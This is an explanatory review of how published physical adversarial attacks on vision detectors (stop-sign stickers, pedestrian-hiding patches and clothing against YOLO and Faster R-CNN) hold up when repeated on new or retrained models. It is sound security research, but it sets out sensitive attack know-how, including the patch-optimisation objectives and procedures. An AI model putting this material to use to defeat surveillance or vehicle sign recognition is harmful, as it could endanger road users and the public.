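# Replicating published physical adversarial attacks on new models and updated systems

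## Physical attacks and what it means to repeat one

A physical adversarial attack is a printed pattern, sticker, wrap or light signal that someone places in the real world so that a computer vision system misses or misreads what is in front of its camera. Researchers have published such attacks against face recognition, surveillance cameras and the sign readers in cars, and many of them worked on one system but failed on the next. In *Area is all you need*, Niederhut (2023) filmed a person wearing a T-shirt covered with a repeating pattern. The vision model YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 89 per cent of the video frames, while its successor YOLOv3 and a third model, Faster R-CNN, detected the wearer in every frame. Niederhut then used the same procedure to compute a new pattern against YOLOv3, which then missed the wearer in every frame.

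Whether YOLOv3 was vulnerable therefore seems to depend on the shirt used in the test. Anyone who repeats a published attack on other equipment faces the same ambiguity, and resolving it takes some knowledge of how these models work and how an attacker designs the pattern.

### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier takes an image cropped to one object and gives it one label. A detector takes a whole scene and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence, usually a number between 0 and 1. The user sets a confidence threshold, and the software discards every box below it. At Niederhut's threshold of 0.4, a person scored at 0.41 counts as found and a person scored at 0.39 counts as missed.

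The difference matters on the road because car cameras don't produce neatly cropped signs. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) add in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that a detector's boxes rarely sit exactly on the object. A pattern on a sign therefore has to work even when it reaches the labelling part of the model slightly shifted and rescaled.

Most of the published attacks target one of two families of detector. Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) works in two stages. A small network slides across a grid of image features and scores nine candidate boxes of different sizes and shapes at each position. This "objectness" score estimates whether a box holds any object. A second network then labels the boxes with high scores. YOLO, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), finds and labels objects in a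 single pass and is much faster. The original version laid a 7 by 7 grid over the image and predicted two boxes per cell, 98 in all, together with their labels.

Several boxes usually cover the same object. Non-maximum suppression, the usual last step, keeps the most confident box and deletes the others that overlap it. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) argue in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that this is why detectors are harder to fool than classifiers: if an attack suppresses one box, the next best takes its place, so the attack has to suppress hundreds or thousands of candidates at once.

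YOLO has since become the name of a long line of models, so saying that an attack works on YOLO means little without a version number. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that YOLOv8 dropped the preset candidate boxes and that YOLOv10 introduced a design, also used in YOLO26, that needs no non-maximum suppression.

### How an attacker computes a patch

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make a vision model err when it appears in the scene. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made one that pushes a classifier towards the label "toaster" whatever else is in the picture. When they put the sticker on a table next to a banana, the classifier's output changed from banana, at 97 per cent confidence, to toaster, at 99 per cent. Two common attacks on detectors are hiding attacks, which make a real object go undetected, and appearing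 attacks, which make the system detect an object that is not there.

For a hiding attack, the attacker looks for the patch that solves

$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{I,\theta}\left[\, S\big(R_{\theta}(I,P)\big) \right]$$

Here *P* is the patch, a grid of pixel colours and the only thing the attacker may change. *I* is a photograph drawn at random from a training collection. *θ* is a few random numbers that set the angle, size and brightness of the patch in that photograph, and *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*I*, *P*) is the photograph with the patch pasted in with those settings. *S* is the score that the target model gives to the object the attacker wants to hide. 𝔼 is the average over many draws of the photograph and random numbers, and *P*\*, given by "arg min", is the patch with the lowest average score. In an appearing attack, the attacker instead maximises the score of an object that is not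 there.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the averaging over random changes, which it calls Expectation Over Transformation. Earlier patterns often lost their effect when the camera moved or the light changed. With the averaging, the team 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints.

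Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) describe one such calculation in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. They ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians and pasted a patch, initially random pixels, onto the middle of each person it found. They rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees either way, varied its size, brightness and contrast, added noise, and ran the detector again. They then worked backwards through the network from the resulting objectness score to find how to change each patch pixel to lower it, adjusted the pixels slightly, and repeated the process. The network's weights stayed fixed. Two penalty terms discouraged colours that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. With the best patch pasted into test photographs and a threshold of 0.4, YOLOv2 found 26 per cent of the people it had found without a patch. With a patch of random noise, it found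 87 per cent, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect.

To handle the many candidate boxes, Wu and colleagues define *S* as the sum of max(*S*<sub>i</sub> + 1, 0)² over all boxes *i*. On their scale, a positive score means that the box holds an object. Boxes already below −1 contribute nothing to the sum, so the optimisation acts only on boxes that might still produce a detection.

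The formula shows two reasons why a repeat may fail. First, *S* is specific to one model with one set of weights, so another model has a different *S*. Second, the range of *θ* is a guess about physical conditions. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that they could only approximate the true range, and the calculation does not ensure that a patch works outside the range its designers chose. Brown and colleagues printed their toaster patch in the paper's appendix for readers to try, and advised keeping it within 20 degrees of upright.

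### When the attacker cannot open the model

Working backwards through the network requires full access to it, and an attack computed with such access is called a white-box attack. Carmakers do not publish their models, so an attacker who wants to fool a car computes the patch on a surrogate model, an accessible one that may behave similarly. The attacker then hopes for transfer, which means that the patch also affects a model it was not computed on. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates to compute patches, then tested the doctored signs on four production cars.

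An attack computed on one model transfers to some models better than others. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, used one classifier, ResNet-50, to compute faint digital changes to 1,000 images, then tested the changed images on other classifiers. With one widely used technique, ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.9 per cent of the images. VGG-16, another convolutional network, mislabelled 57.9 per cent, and ViT, which is a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network, mislabelled only 14.5 per cent. A stronger technique raised the figure for ViT to 46.3 per cent. These results are for classifiers and digital images, so the numbers do not apply to printed patches, but they show that the outcome depends on the attack technique as well as the target.

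An attack can transfer from one model to another without transferring back. Niederhut's YOLOv3 pattern hid the wearer from the older YOLOv2 in 53 per cent of frames, but the YOLOv2 pattern never worked on YOLOv3. To improve transfer, researchers often compute one patch against several models together. Brown and colleagues did this with classifiers in 2017, and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports substantial losses of accuracy on detectors that were not used to compute the patch.

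### Three kinds of repetition

"Replicating" an attack can mean quite different experiments. In a direct re-run, the tester presents the original object, image or footage to another system. Lu and colleagues did this by running two detectors on another team's photographs and videos of doctored stop signs.

A rebuilt attack is one that other people recreate from the published description, and even a careful rebuild is not identical to the original. Wang, Xie and colleagues had to rebuild three sign attacks because none of the original teams had released their code. They consulted all three teams but still could not match every setting. Against the surrogate models, two of the rebuilt attacks performed about as well as the originals, and the third performed clearly better.

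In a re-optimised attack, someone runs the same method again on the new target, as Niederhut did for YOLOv3. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) also changed the method. The researchers started with an algorithm for fooling sign classifiers, but its patterns were insufficient against detectors, so they extended the algorithm and recomputed the stickers.

The line between a direct re-run and a rebuilt attack is not always clear. A tester who reprints a pattern from a figure in a paper keeps the original design but changes the ink, size and resolution. Such a test is closer to a rebuilt attack, because a failure may come from the copying.

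A repetition may test one printed object, the method that produced it, or the general claim that some physical pattern can make the system err. What the repetition can establish depends on which of these it is meant to test.

| | The printed object | The method | The general weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct re-run | Yes | No | Only if it succeeds |
| Rebuilt attack | No, the object is new | Yes, but a failure may be the rebuilder's mistake | Only if it succeeds |
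| Re-optimised attack | No, the object is new | Yes, against the new target | Yes if it succeeds; a failure is some evidence against it |

The right-hand column is lopsided because a successful attack proves more than a failed one. One working pattern is enough to show that a system has the weakness, whoever made the pattern and however many others failed. A failed direct re-run is very little evidence that the system lacks the weakness, since nobody designed the old pattern for the new system. In October 2017 Lu and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN recognised the doctored stop signs about as well as ordinary ones. Six months later *ShapeShifter* (2018) presented an attack, computed for Faster R-CNN, that did fool it. Failed re-optimised attacks are stronger evidence, especially if competent people tried several methods, but they never prove that the system lacks the weakness.

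### What can differ between the original and the repeat

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) divides a physical attack into four steps: computing the pattern, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor, and the attack itself. A replication can differ from the original at any of these steps, and also in how the tester measures success.

- The model may have another architecture, or the same architecture with new weights after retraining. It may also receive its images at another resolution. When Niederhut shrank the video frames to a quarter of their width and height, the share of frames in which YOLOv2 missed the wearer fell from 89 to 7 per cent.
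- The printed object varies with the printer, the material and above all the size. One of Niederhut's earlier patches hid its wearer in 43 per cent of frames when it measured 35 by 25 centimetres on the shirt. At 25 by 19 centimetres the same design managed 22 per cent.
- The scene brings its own distances, angles and light; *AdvScene* (2026) lists these among the central difficulties of physical attacks. Placement matters too. Thys and colleagues had computed their patch for the middle of the body, and it tended to fail when it sat elsewhere.
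- The sensor includes the lens, the chip and the processing that turns raw light readings into an image. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites work in which differences between cameras strongly affected whether an attack held up. Wu and colleagues, after photographing small paper figures "dressed" in their patches, also put most of the loss between screen and street down to the imaging process. New camera hardware in a car often comes with a new model, as with the stickers that made 2016 Teslas read a 35 mph sign as 85 but had no visible effect on a 2020 vehicle in brief tests by the security company McAfee, described in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020).
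- The surrounding software decides what becomes of a detection. A researcher with a laptop sees the detector's output for every frame. In a car the tester usually sees only the dashboard, and in the cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues drove, a speed limit appeared there only once the car was passing the sign.
- The success measure may be the attack success rate, the share of frames or of whole trials in which the attack has its intended effect. It may also be the fall in average precision, a score that sums up a detector's accuracy across all confidence thresholds. The two can disagree. One of Niederhut's shirts lowered YOLOv2's average confidence in the wearer from 0.83 to 0.70, a real effect, yet the wearer stayed above the threshold in every frame and the attack success rate was zero.

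A test on a production car changes most of these at once, so a failure there is hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues ran a simpler test in 2017, keeping the original team's signs and footage and replacing the classifier with a detector.

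## The 2017 stop signs shown to object detectors

Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) made those signs for *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*. Earlier that July, Lu's group had published *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017). They had filmed altered stop signs outdoors and found that a detector still worked well, and they suspected that the changing distance and angle disrupted the pattern. Evtimov and colleagues replied that Lu's group had used changes too faint for people to see and printed them on A4 paper. Their own changes were clearly visible but meant to look like wear or vandalism.

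### Signs made for two classifiers

The team altered stop signs in two ways. In the poster attack, they covered the whole sign with a print that looked like a faded stop sign. In the sticker attack, they added a few printed patches to a real sign, either as blocks of abstract art or as graffiti spelling LOVE and HATE.

The team computed the patterns against two classifiers of their own. LISA-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers, distinguished 17 kinds of American sign with 91 per cent accuracy. They trained GTSRB-CNN on German signs, but replaced the German stop signs with American ones because they had no German stop sign to test on. Both classifiers took images of 32 by 32 pixels.

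In the stationary test, the team photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. They counted a success only if the classifier labeled an unaltered sign correctly from the same position and labeled the altered one Speed Limit 45, the target they had chosen. Against LISA-CNN, the poster and the abstract stickers succeeded in all 15 photographs and the graffiti in 10. Some of these successes were narrow. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the sign with abstract stickers scored 0.37 for Speed Limit 45 and 0.31 for Stop, which counts as a full success because a classifier must output a label.

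For the moving test, the researchers filmed the sign with a smartphone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph, and checked every tenth frame. LISA-CNN classified the sign as Speed Limit 45 in all 37 frames with the poster and in 28 of 33 with the abstract stickers. GTSRB-CNN classified it as Speed Limit 80 in 28 of 32 frames with separate stickers computed for that model.

Someone cropped each picture to the sign by hand before the model classified it. Coverage of the result left out this step as the news spread. *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs*, an August 2017 post on the blog Schneier on Security, described the result as confusing "the road sign detection algorithms of self-driving cars".

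### The October re-run

Lu and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN, in their standard configurations, on the same pictures, uncropped. Both detectors were trained on MS-COCO, a public set of photographs labelled with 80 kinds of everyday object. Both detected the stop sign in every sample photograph from the original paper. In the driving videos, they detected signs altered with a poster or stickers about as well as unaltered ones.

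The downloaded videos had fairly low resolution, so Lu's group asked for better ones. Evtimov's team supplied the full-resolution files and commented on the draft. With the sharper video, YOLO did better, and Faster R-CNN detected even small, distant signs. YOLO performed worse than Faster R-CNN throughout and stopped detecting signs, including real ones, earlier as they shrank in the frame.

The evidence is annotated video that Lu and colleagues posted online. They give no frame counts, and write that the effects are so strong that "there is no point in significance testing". That is reasonable for their main claim, because a pattern that had produced the wrong label in most or all frames no longer had an obvious effect. But "about as well" is consistent with a modest effect, especially on YOLO, and only a count of frames at matched distances could have ruled one out.

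The detectors also could not make the mistake the signs were designed to cause, which was to classify a stop sign as a Speed Limit 45 sign. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), a survey, points out that the stop sign is the only traffic sign among the classes of a YOLO model trained on MS-COCO. The altered signs could succeed only by going undetected or by being classified as another object, such as a clock or a kite, and nobody had optimized them for either result.

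### Why a detector might resist

Lu and colleagues thought that hand cropping had made the attack much easier. A sign 40 feet away is an eighth as wide in the picture as the same sign at 5 feet, but if both are cropped closely and resized to 32 by 32 pixels, they reach the classifier at the same size. A sign seen from the side looks narrower, and stretching its crop to a square mostly corrects this. The classifier's inputs therefore varied much less than the list of distances and angles suggests. The first version of the signs paper did not explain how the team had cropped the images, so Lu's group had to guess. A later version confirmed that the team had cropped them by hand, to match the clean images used to compute the pattern.

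The crop also made the target small. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 pixels, nearly all on the sign. Lu and colleagues estimated that each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many, so an attacker may have to change more of them. YOLO also uses features from outside the box to decide what is inside it, whereas a close crop removes the surroundings. Lu and colleagues also expected detectors to keep placing boxes imprecisely, because more accurate boxes would require searching more candidates, which produces more false alarms.

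Lu and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for doubt. A good classifier gets nearly all ordinary pictures right, so the pictures that fool it must be rare. Yet a sign that fools it from every viewpoint implies a connected family of such pictures, covering changes in two viewing angles and in distance. It is unclear why a network's rare mistakes would follow the movements of a camera, though the network may learn this from seeing objects from many sides in training. Lu and colleagues preferred the simpler explanation that cropping had removed most of the variation, so no such family was needed to explain the results.

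Evtimov's team later tested the effect of imprecise cropping by cropping the images at random while keeping most of the sign in the picture. The abstract stickers then produced the intended label in 70 per cent of cases on LISA-CNN, down from 100, and in 60 per cent on GTSRB-CNN, down from 80. But the classifiers still gave a wrong label in 90 and 100 per cent of cases, respectively. Since poor cropping seldom prevented misclassification, imprecise boxes alone can hardly explain why the signs had so little effect on YOLO and Faster R-CNN.

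A simpler possible explanation is that the stickers failed to transfer to new models. Evtimov's team had computed each set of stickers with full access to one classifier, and they listed attacks on closed models as an open question. The detectors that Lu and colleagues tested differed from those classifiers in weights and training photographs as well as design. The same signs might also have failed on a third classifier given neat 32 by 32 crops. Testing one would have helped to separate a detector's natural resistance from ordinary failure to transfer, but the October paper has no such test.

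### New patterns computed for detectors

Two months later, Lu's group produced the kind of pattern they had been unable to find. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) started with 22 videos taken by a camera approaching stop signs. They marked the sign's eight corners by hand in five frames from each video so they could paste a trial pattern into every frame at the right size and angle. They then adjusted the pattern to lower the highest stop-sign score that Faster R-CNN gave to any box, averaged over the training frames.

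Pasted in digitally, the three resulting patterns worked very well. Faster R-CNN found the sign in 1 of 110 frames, 10 of 110 and 1 of 40. Printed and stuck to a real sign, they were much less impressive:

| Printed pattern | Frames in which Faster R-CNN found the altered sign | Frames in which it found a real sign nearby |
|---|---|---|
| First | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
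| Third, the most extreme | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

Only the third pattern clearly had an effect. The real sign was 20 inches across and the altered signs were 30, so the comparison probably understates the attacks' effect somewhat. The real-sign results in the right-hand column are still essential. In one set of distant shots against the sky, Faster R-CNN missed the real sign in all 19 frames and the first pattern in 18. Without the real sign for comparison, the first pattern would appear to have a 95 per cent success rate.

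Lu and colleagues also tried confining the pattern to a small region, as a sticker would. Even in digital tests, this hid some distant signs but no nearer ones, and they reported that localised attacks fail. That same month, the original team published stickers that worked, in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). They accepted that detectors are harder to fool "by the same set of adversarial examples", so they had computed two new rectangular stickers against YOLOv2. According to their blog post, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (2017), YOLO detected the sign only when the camera came within about 3 or 4 feet. The note gave no frame counts either, and the team left the algorithm for a later paper.

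That paper was *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, and it explains what the team had to change. The old method minimised an error on a single label. For a detector they instead minimised

$$J_d(x) = \max_{s,\,b}\; P(s, b, \text{stop sign}, x)$$

Here *x* is the whole picture, *s* runs over the 361 cells of YOLOv2's grid and *b* over the five boxes in each cell, and *P* is the probability that the box holds a stop sign. The attack lowers the highest of these 1,805 values, and the detector misses the sign once that value falls below the confidence threshold. The team's early patterns stopped working as soon as the sign moved to another part of the picture, so they placed and rotated the sign at random in every round of the calculation. They also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, because speckled patterns lost their effect at a distance.

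They then filmed the signs from 30 feet away until the sign left the picture, and counted the frames in which the detector found no stop sign:

| | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
| YOLOv2, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

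The Faster R-CNN rows measure transfer, since the team had computed the patterns on YOLOv2 alone. Indoors the poster seems to have transferred without loss, but the two detectors used different thresholds. The YOLOv2 set-up kept any box scoring at least 0.1, while the Faster R-CNN software discarded everything below 0.8, so a sign scored at 0.7 would count as detected by YOLOv2 but missed by Faster R-CNN. There are also no counts for an unaltered sign on the same approach, so some of the misses, particularly outdoors, may not be due to the attack.

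The same paper includes an early example of an appearing attack. When several copies of another sticker were on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25 to 79 per cent of frames, depending on the video.

The researchers also became more cautious in their claims about cars. In the December blog post, they wrote that a real self-driving car would not see their altered sign. In 2018, they called the effect on a complete vehicle an open question. Others later investigated it by rebuilding the attack and testing it on production cars.

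### *ShapeShifter* and the limits of the October result

*ShapeShifter* criticized both December papers. It objected that Lu's printed sign was so heavily altered, and filmed against such a poor background, that even people would struggle to see it. Lu's group had acknowledged that low contrast with a tree might have helped the attack. *ShapeShifter* also noted that Eykholt's team gave no method for making its stickers and showed them only in a short-range indoor video.

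Their own attack averaged over random changes, a method Athalye and colleagues had introduced for classifiers. Faster R-CNN prunes boxes between its two stages, which blocks backpropagation through the whole network. The team therefore ran the first stage normally, treated the surviving boxes as fixed, and attacked all their labels together. They altered only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white lettering. They released their code.

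For the road test, the researchers set up each altered sign beside a real one in a car park and drove towards the pair at 5 to 15 mph from about 200 feet away. They counted any detection scoring at least 0.3, a stricter test for the attacker than the software's default of 0.5. Faster R-CNN found the real sign in every frame. It recognised the sign designed to look like a person as a stop sign in one of 405 frames, labelled it a person in 190 and detected nothing in 214. It never recognised a second sign, designed to look like a sports ball, as a stop sign in 445 frames, or a third, designed with no particular target, in 367 frames.

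These results do not overturn the October re-run, in which the July signs had little visible effect on the two detectors Lu's group tried. The original team computed new patterns rather than defend the old ones. But the expectation that Lu and colleagues drew from the re-run was wrong. They had thought it more likely that a pattern would fool a detector "just occasionally", under the right circumstances, and the *ShapeShifter* signs did so for almost the whole approach. Still, they had put "(currently)" in their title and written "We do not claim that detectors are necessarily immune", so readers who took the paper as proof that detectors were safe read too much into it.

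*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, separates the two claims. It calls these particular road signs "currently not dangerous to object detection models" but lists other attacks that do fool detectors. Neither claim shows much about cars, because all of these experiments used general-purpose detectors. The *ShapeShifter* team themselves doubted that a carmaker would use a model trained to recognise sports balls.

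They also tested whether the signs fooled other detectors, using the indoor photographs and seven more detectors trained on the same MS-COCO pictures. Six of the seven found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the untargeted sign, and the seventh found one in 12. The sign designed to look like a person was more effective. One detector missed the stop sign in 14 photographs and another missed it in 13. But a version of Faster R-CNN built on a different image network, ResNet-101, recognised it as a stop sign in all 15. Anyone who repeated the attack only on that version could have accurately reported that it did not fool Faster R-CNN.

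## Old patches on newer and retrained detectors

Since *ShapeShifter*, researchers have tried old patches on dozens of newer models, mostly by digitally pasting or rendering them into images. The results range from no effect to nearly the full effect.

### Why new weights can defeat a patch

An attacker computes a patch from one model's gradient, a list of numbers that give how fast a detection's score rises as each pixel gets brighter. On a new model, the effect depends on the new model's gradient instead. For a small change to the picture,

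$$S_{\text{new}}(x+\delta) \;\approx\; S_{\text{new}}(x) + g_{\text{new}}\cdot\delta$$

Here *x* is the picture without the patch, *δ* is the change the patch makes to each pixel, and *g*<sub>new</sub> is the new model's gradient. The dot means multiplying pixel by pixel and adding up the results.

Suppose an old and a new model both score a person at 0.9 in a three-pixel picture, and the confidence threshold is 0.5. The old model's gradient is (3, −2, 1), and the attacker can change each pixel by 0.1. The change that lowers the old model's score most is *δ* = (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), which changes it by −0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.6. The score falls to 0.3, so the old model no longer detects the person. If the new model's gradient is (2, 1, 2), the same *δ* changes its score by only −0.2 + 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3, to 0.6, and it still detects the person. A patch computed for the new model, (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1),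 would lower its score to 0.4 and hide the person again. With a threshold of 0.7, the old patch would also have hidden the person from the new model.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) measured this on classifiers of handwritten digits. The closer two models' gradients were in direction, the more similar the attacks computed on them were. The size of the gradient also matters, because a model with a larger gradient reacts more strongly to any patch. If the new model's gradient in the example were twice as large, the old patch would bring its score to 0.3.

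The formula is only a rough approximation for a printed patch. A patch replaces part of someone's clothing with quite different colours, and the gradient at the original picture is a poor guide to the effect of such a large change. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) found that as an attack on one classifier proceeds step by step, that classifier's gradient and another model's may diverge further. Two models with similar gradients at the original picture can therefore have different gradients by the time the patch is finished.

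Several differences between detectors can change the gradient's direction. A retrained model may rely on different visual features. Training data also matters. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (Bayer, Münch and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which attacks transferred better between detectors that shared more training data. Resizing changes which details of the patch reach the network. The output stage may also differ. Many early patches lower YOLOv2's objectness score, which YOLOv8 no longer computes, so Bayer's team needed three formulas to attack six families of detector.

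### The same design, trained again

The best evidence on retraining comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained their own copies of four detectors from scratch. They pasted each patch onto people in photographs and measured average precision out of 100. They also pasted plain grey rectangles to measure how much of the drop in average precision comes from covering part of the body.

| Model on which they computed the patch | Patch, original weights | Patch, retrained | Grey, original weights | Grey, retrained |
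|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 7.5 | 48.0 | 47.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 17.8 | 36.1 | 65.6 | 57.5 |
| Faster R-CNN (R50-C4) | 24.5 | 24.5 | 45.9 | 49.6 |
| Faster R-CNN (R50-FPN) | 23.5 | 19.6 | 50.0 | 50.8 |

Three of the patches transferred well to the retrained models. Wu and colleagues conclude that all of them did, but the YOLOv3 patch lost more than half its effect. It lowered average precision by 48 points more than the grey rectangle did on the original weights, but by only 21 points more on the new ones. The retrained YOLOv3 was also less accurate on pictures without patches, 74.5 against 81.6, so something besides the random seed had probably changed. The test used only one retrained copy of each model, so it can't show how much changing the seed alone would affect the patches.

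In another digital test, the same team applied patches computed on models trained with MS-COCO to detectors trained with Pascal VOC, a different collection of photographs. The patches still lowered accuracy by large margins, and the VOC-trained detectors were more vulnerable than the COCO-trained ones.

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, retrained a detector specifically to resist patches. They computed patches against YOLOv10, retrained it with patches pasted onto about a quarter of the people in its training pictures, then computed new patches against the retrained model. They ran this cycle five times. Every retrained model resisted the first generation of patches better than the original did, but newly computed patches still worked, and retraining only partly restored the detector's accuracy.

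Retraining in the loop also brought back part of an old weakness, so a patch that fails one test may still work on a later model. When each round of training used only the three newest patches, the model did worse against the previous generation of patches than its predecessor had. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at 0.58 or 0.59 out of 1, so a normal benchmark would not have revealed the change. Including all the earlier patches in each round fixed the problem. All of these tests were digital, and each patch took about three and a half hours to compute.

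### The next version of YOLO

Tests of YOLOv2 patches on YOLOv3 have produced very different results. In Wu and colleagues' digital test, the YOLOv2 patch lowered YOLOv3's score to 18.1, almost as far as YOLOv3's own patch did. Niederhut's printed YOLOv2 shirt never worked on YOLOv3. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), which displayed patches on screens fixed to a car, reports average success rates of 10.5 to 13.8 per cent, but the patches worked very well on YOLOv3 over one part of the camera's path and poorly from the side of the car. Two testers using the same screens and detector could therefore have reported opposite results if they had tested from different positions.

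*CBA* (2023), a study of patches against aerial detectors, also found that a YOLOv2 patch transferred weakly. It suggests that a patch computed on a poor detector becomes only strong enough to beat that detector. This explanation is a guess, but a larger digital comparison is consistent with it. In 2024 Bayer and colleagues computed ten patches on each of 28 detectors and tried all 280 on every model. Larger models usually produced patches that transferred better than those from smaller models of the same family. The big YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models produced the patches that transferred best and were also the most resistant to patches from other families. Transfer from an old detector to a new one is therefore the harder direction, so testing an old patch on a new detector will tend to understate what an attacker could do with a current surrogate model.

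In that comparison, the YOLO-NAS family was more vulnerable to patches optimised on almost every other family than to patches optimised on YOLO-NAS itself. Testing it only with re-optimised patches would therefore have underestimated its vulnerability. Re-optimising is normally the harder test for a detector, but it depends on the optimiser finding a good patch for that model.

Newer patches have transferred more easily to later detector versions. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) computed splinter-camouflage patterns on one YOLOv10 model by shifting the positions of 256 coloured cells, then rendered them as clothing on computer-generated people. Compared with random patterns in the same colours, they lowered the average precision of YOLOv9, v10, v11 and v12 models by a mean of 37 points out of 100. The drop ranged from 18 points for the large YOLOv9e to 51 for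 YOLOv10s. Repainting the cells in another set of colours removed nearly all of the effect on YOLOv10, so someone who rebuilt the pattern in the wrong colours could easily conclude that the detector was robust. The study was entirely digital, so it doesn't show how much colour error printing would add.

### Old patches as baselines in new papers

A paper that introduces a new attack nearly always compares it with older ones in the baseline rows of its tables. Together, these rows are a large collection of re-runs, though few people read them that way. Researchers presenting a new attack benefit if the old patch does badly, and they have little reason to find out why it did.

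In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed clothing to hide pedestrians from high roadside cameras. For comparison, they rendered seven older patterns on 3D figures from the files the original teams had released. All seven had been generated using YOLOv2. The table has four rows, which are enough to show the trend. AdvPatch usually refers to the 2019 patch by Thys's team. Among the older patterns, NatPatch was the strongest on YOLOv2 and AdvReal transferred best to other detectors. The YOLOv2 column gives the attack success rate, and the other columns give the share of people missed. All figures are percentages from digital tests.

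| Pattern | YOLOv2 | YOLOv8n | YOLOv10n | YOLOv12n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 52.6 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| NatPatch | 69.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| AdvReal | 54.1 | 17.1 | 14.1 | 7.4 |
| AdvSerial | 89.7 | 36.2 | 33.0 | 7.6 |

The old patterns still worked on YOLOv2, the model they were designed to attack, where they scored higher than the 13 to 17 per cent for plain white, grey and random-noise clothing. Copying errors alone therefore do not explain their low scores on newer models. But the comparison on newer models did not include plain clothing, so some of the few misses may be people the detector would have missed anyway. The new pattern, also computed on YOLOv2, did hardly better than AdvReal on YOLOv12n.

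Huang's team gave every pattern the same area of cloth, which may have disadvantaged the patch from Thys's team, designed for one spot in the middle of the body. Baseline results are most convincing when the baseline does well, because the testers have an interest in beating it. In the same paper's test with printed garments, YOLOv5n detected a standing person 8.4 per cent of the time in AdvTexture, an older pattern, and 8.7 per cent in the new one. The new pattern did better when the person swung their arms, with a detection rate of 29 per cent against 61 per cent for AdvTexture.

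Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* that AdvPatch cuts YOLOv8's mean average precision from 100 to 16.2 in a digital comparison, whereas YOLOv8n in Huang's pictures still found 92 per cent of the people wearing it. The measures differ, since Yan's team counts whatever the detector found in the clean picture as correct, so its scale starts at 100. Probably more important, Yan's team may well have recomputed the older attacks for each detector, as it did for its own method, TriPatch, in that comparison. In that case, Huang tested the original AdvPatch, while Yan's team tested a new patch made with the same method.

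In TriPatch's transfer results, which cover eight detectors including YOLOv2 to YOLOv9, the column headings also contradict the accompanying text about which models supplied the patches and which were attacked. Depending on which is right, a YOLOv2 patch leaves YOLOv9 with a score of either 15.67 or 0.31 on a set of pedestrian photographs. The 15.67 reading is more plausible, because the other would mean that a YOLOv2 patch reduces Faster R-CNN to 1.15 while Faster R-CNN's own patch reduces it only to 28.40. The results include no grey or random patch for comparison. The team also printed a patch, but tested it only up to 1.5 metres from the camera.

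### Different architectures and transformers

Huang and colleagues also tested their own patterns on different detector designs, again using rendered figures. The pattern computed on YOLOv5 succeeded 87.05 per cent of the time on YOLOv2, an older detector. Patterns from the YOLO models succeeded only 3.81 to 29.90 per cent of the time on Faster R-CNN. Plain clothing scored about 5 to 6 per cent on that detector, so the weakest pattern did no better than plain clothing.

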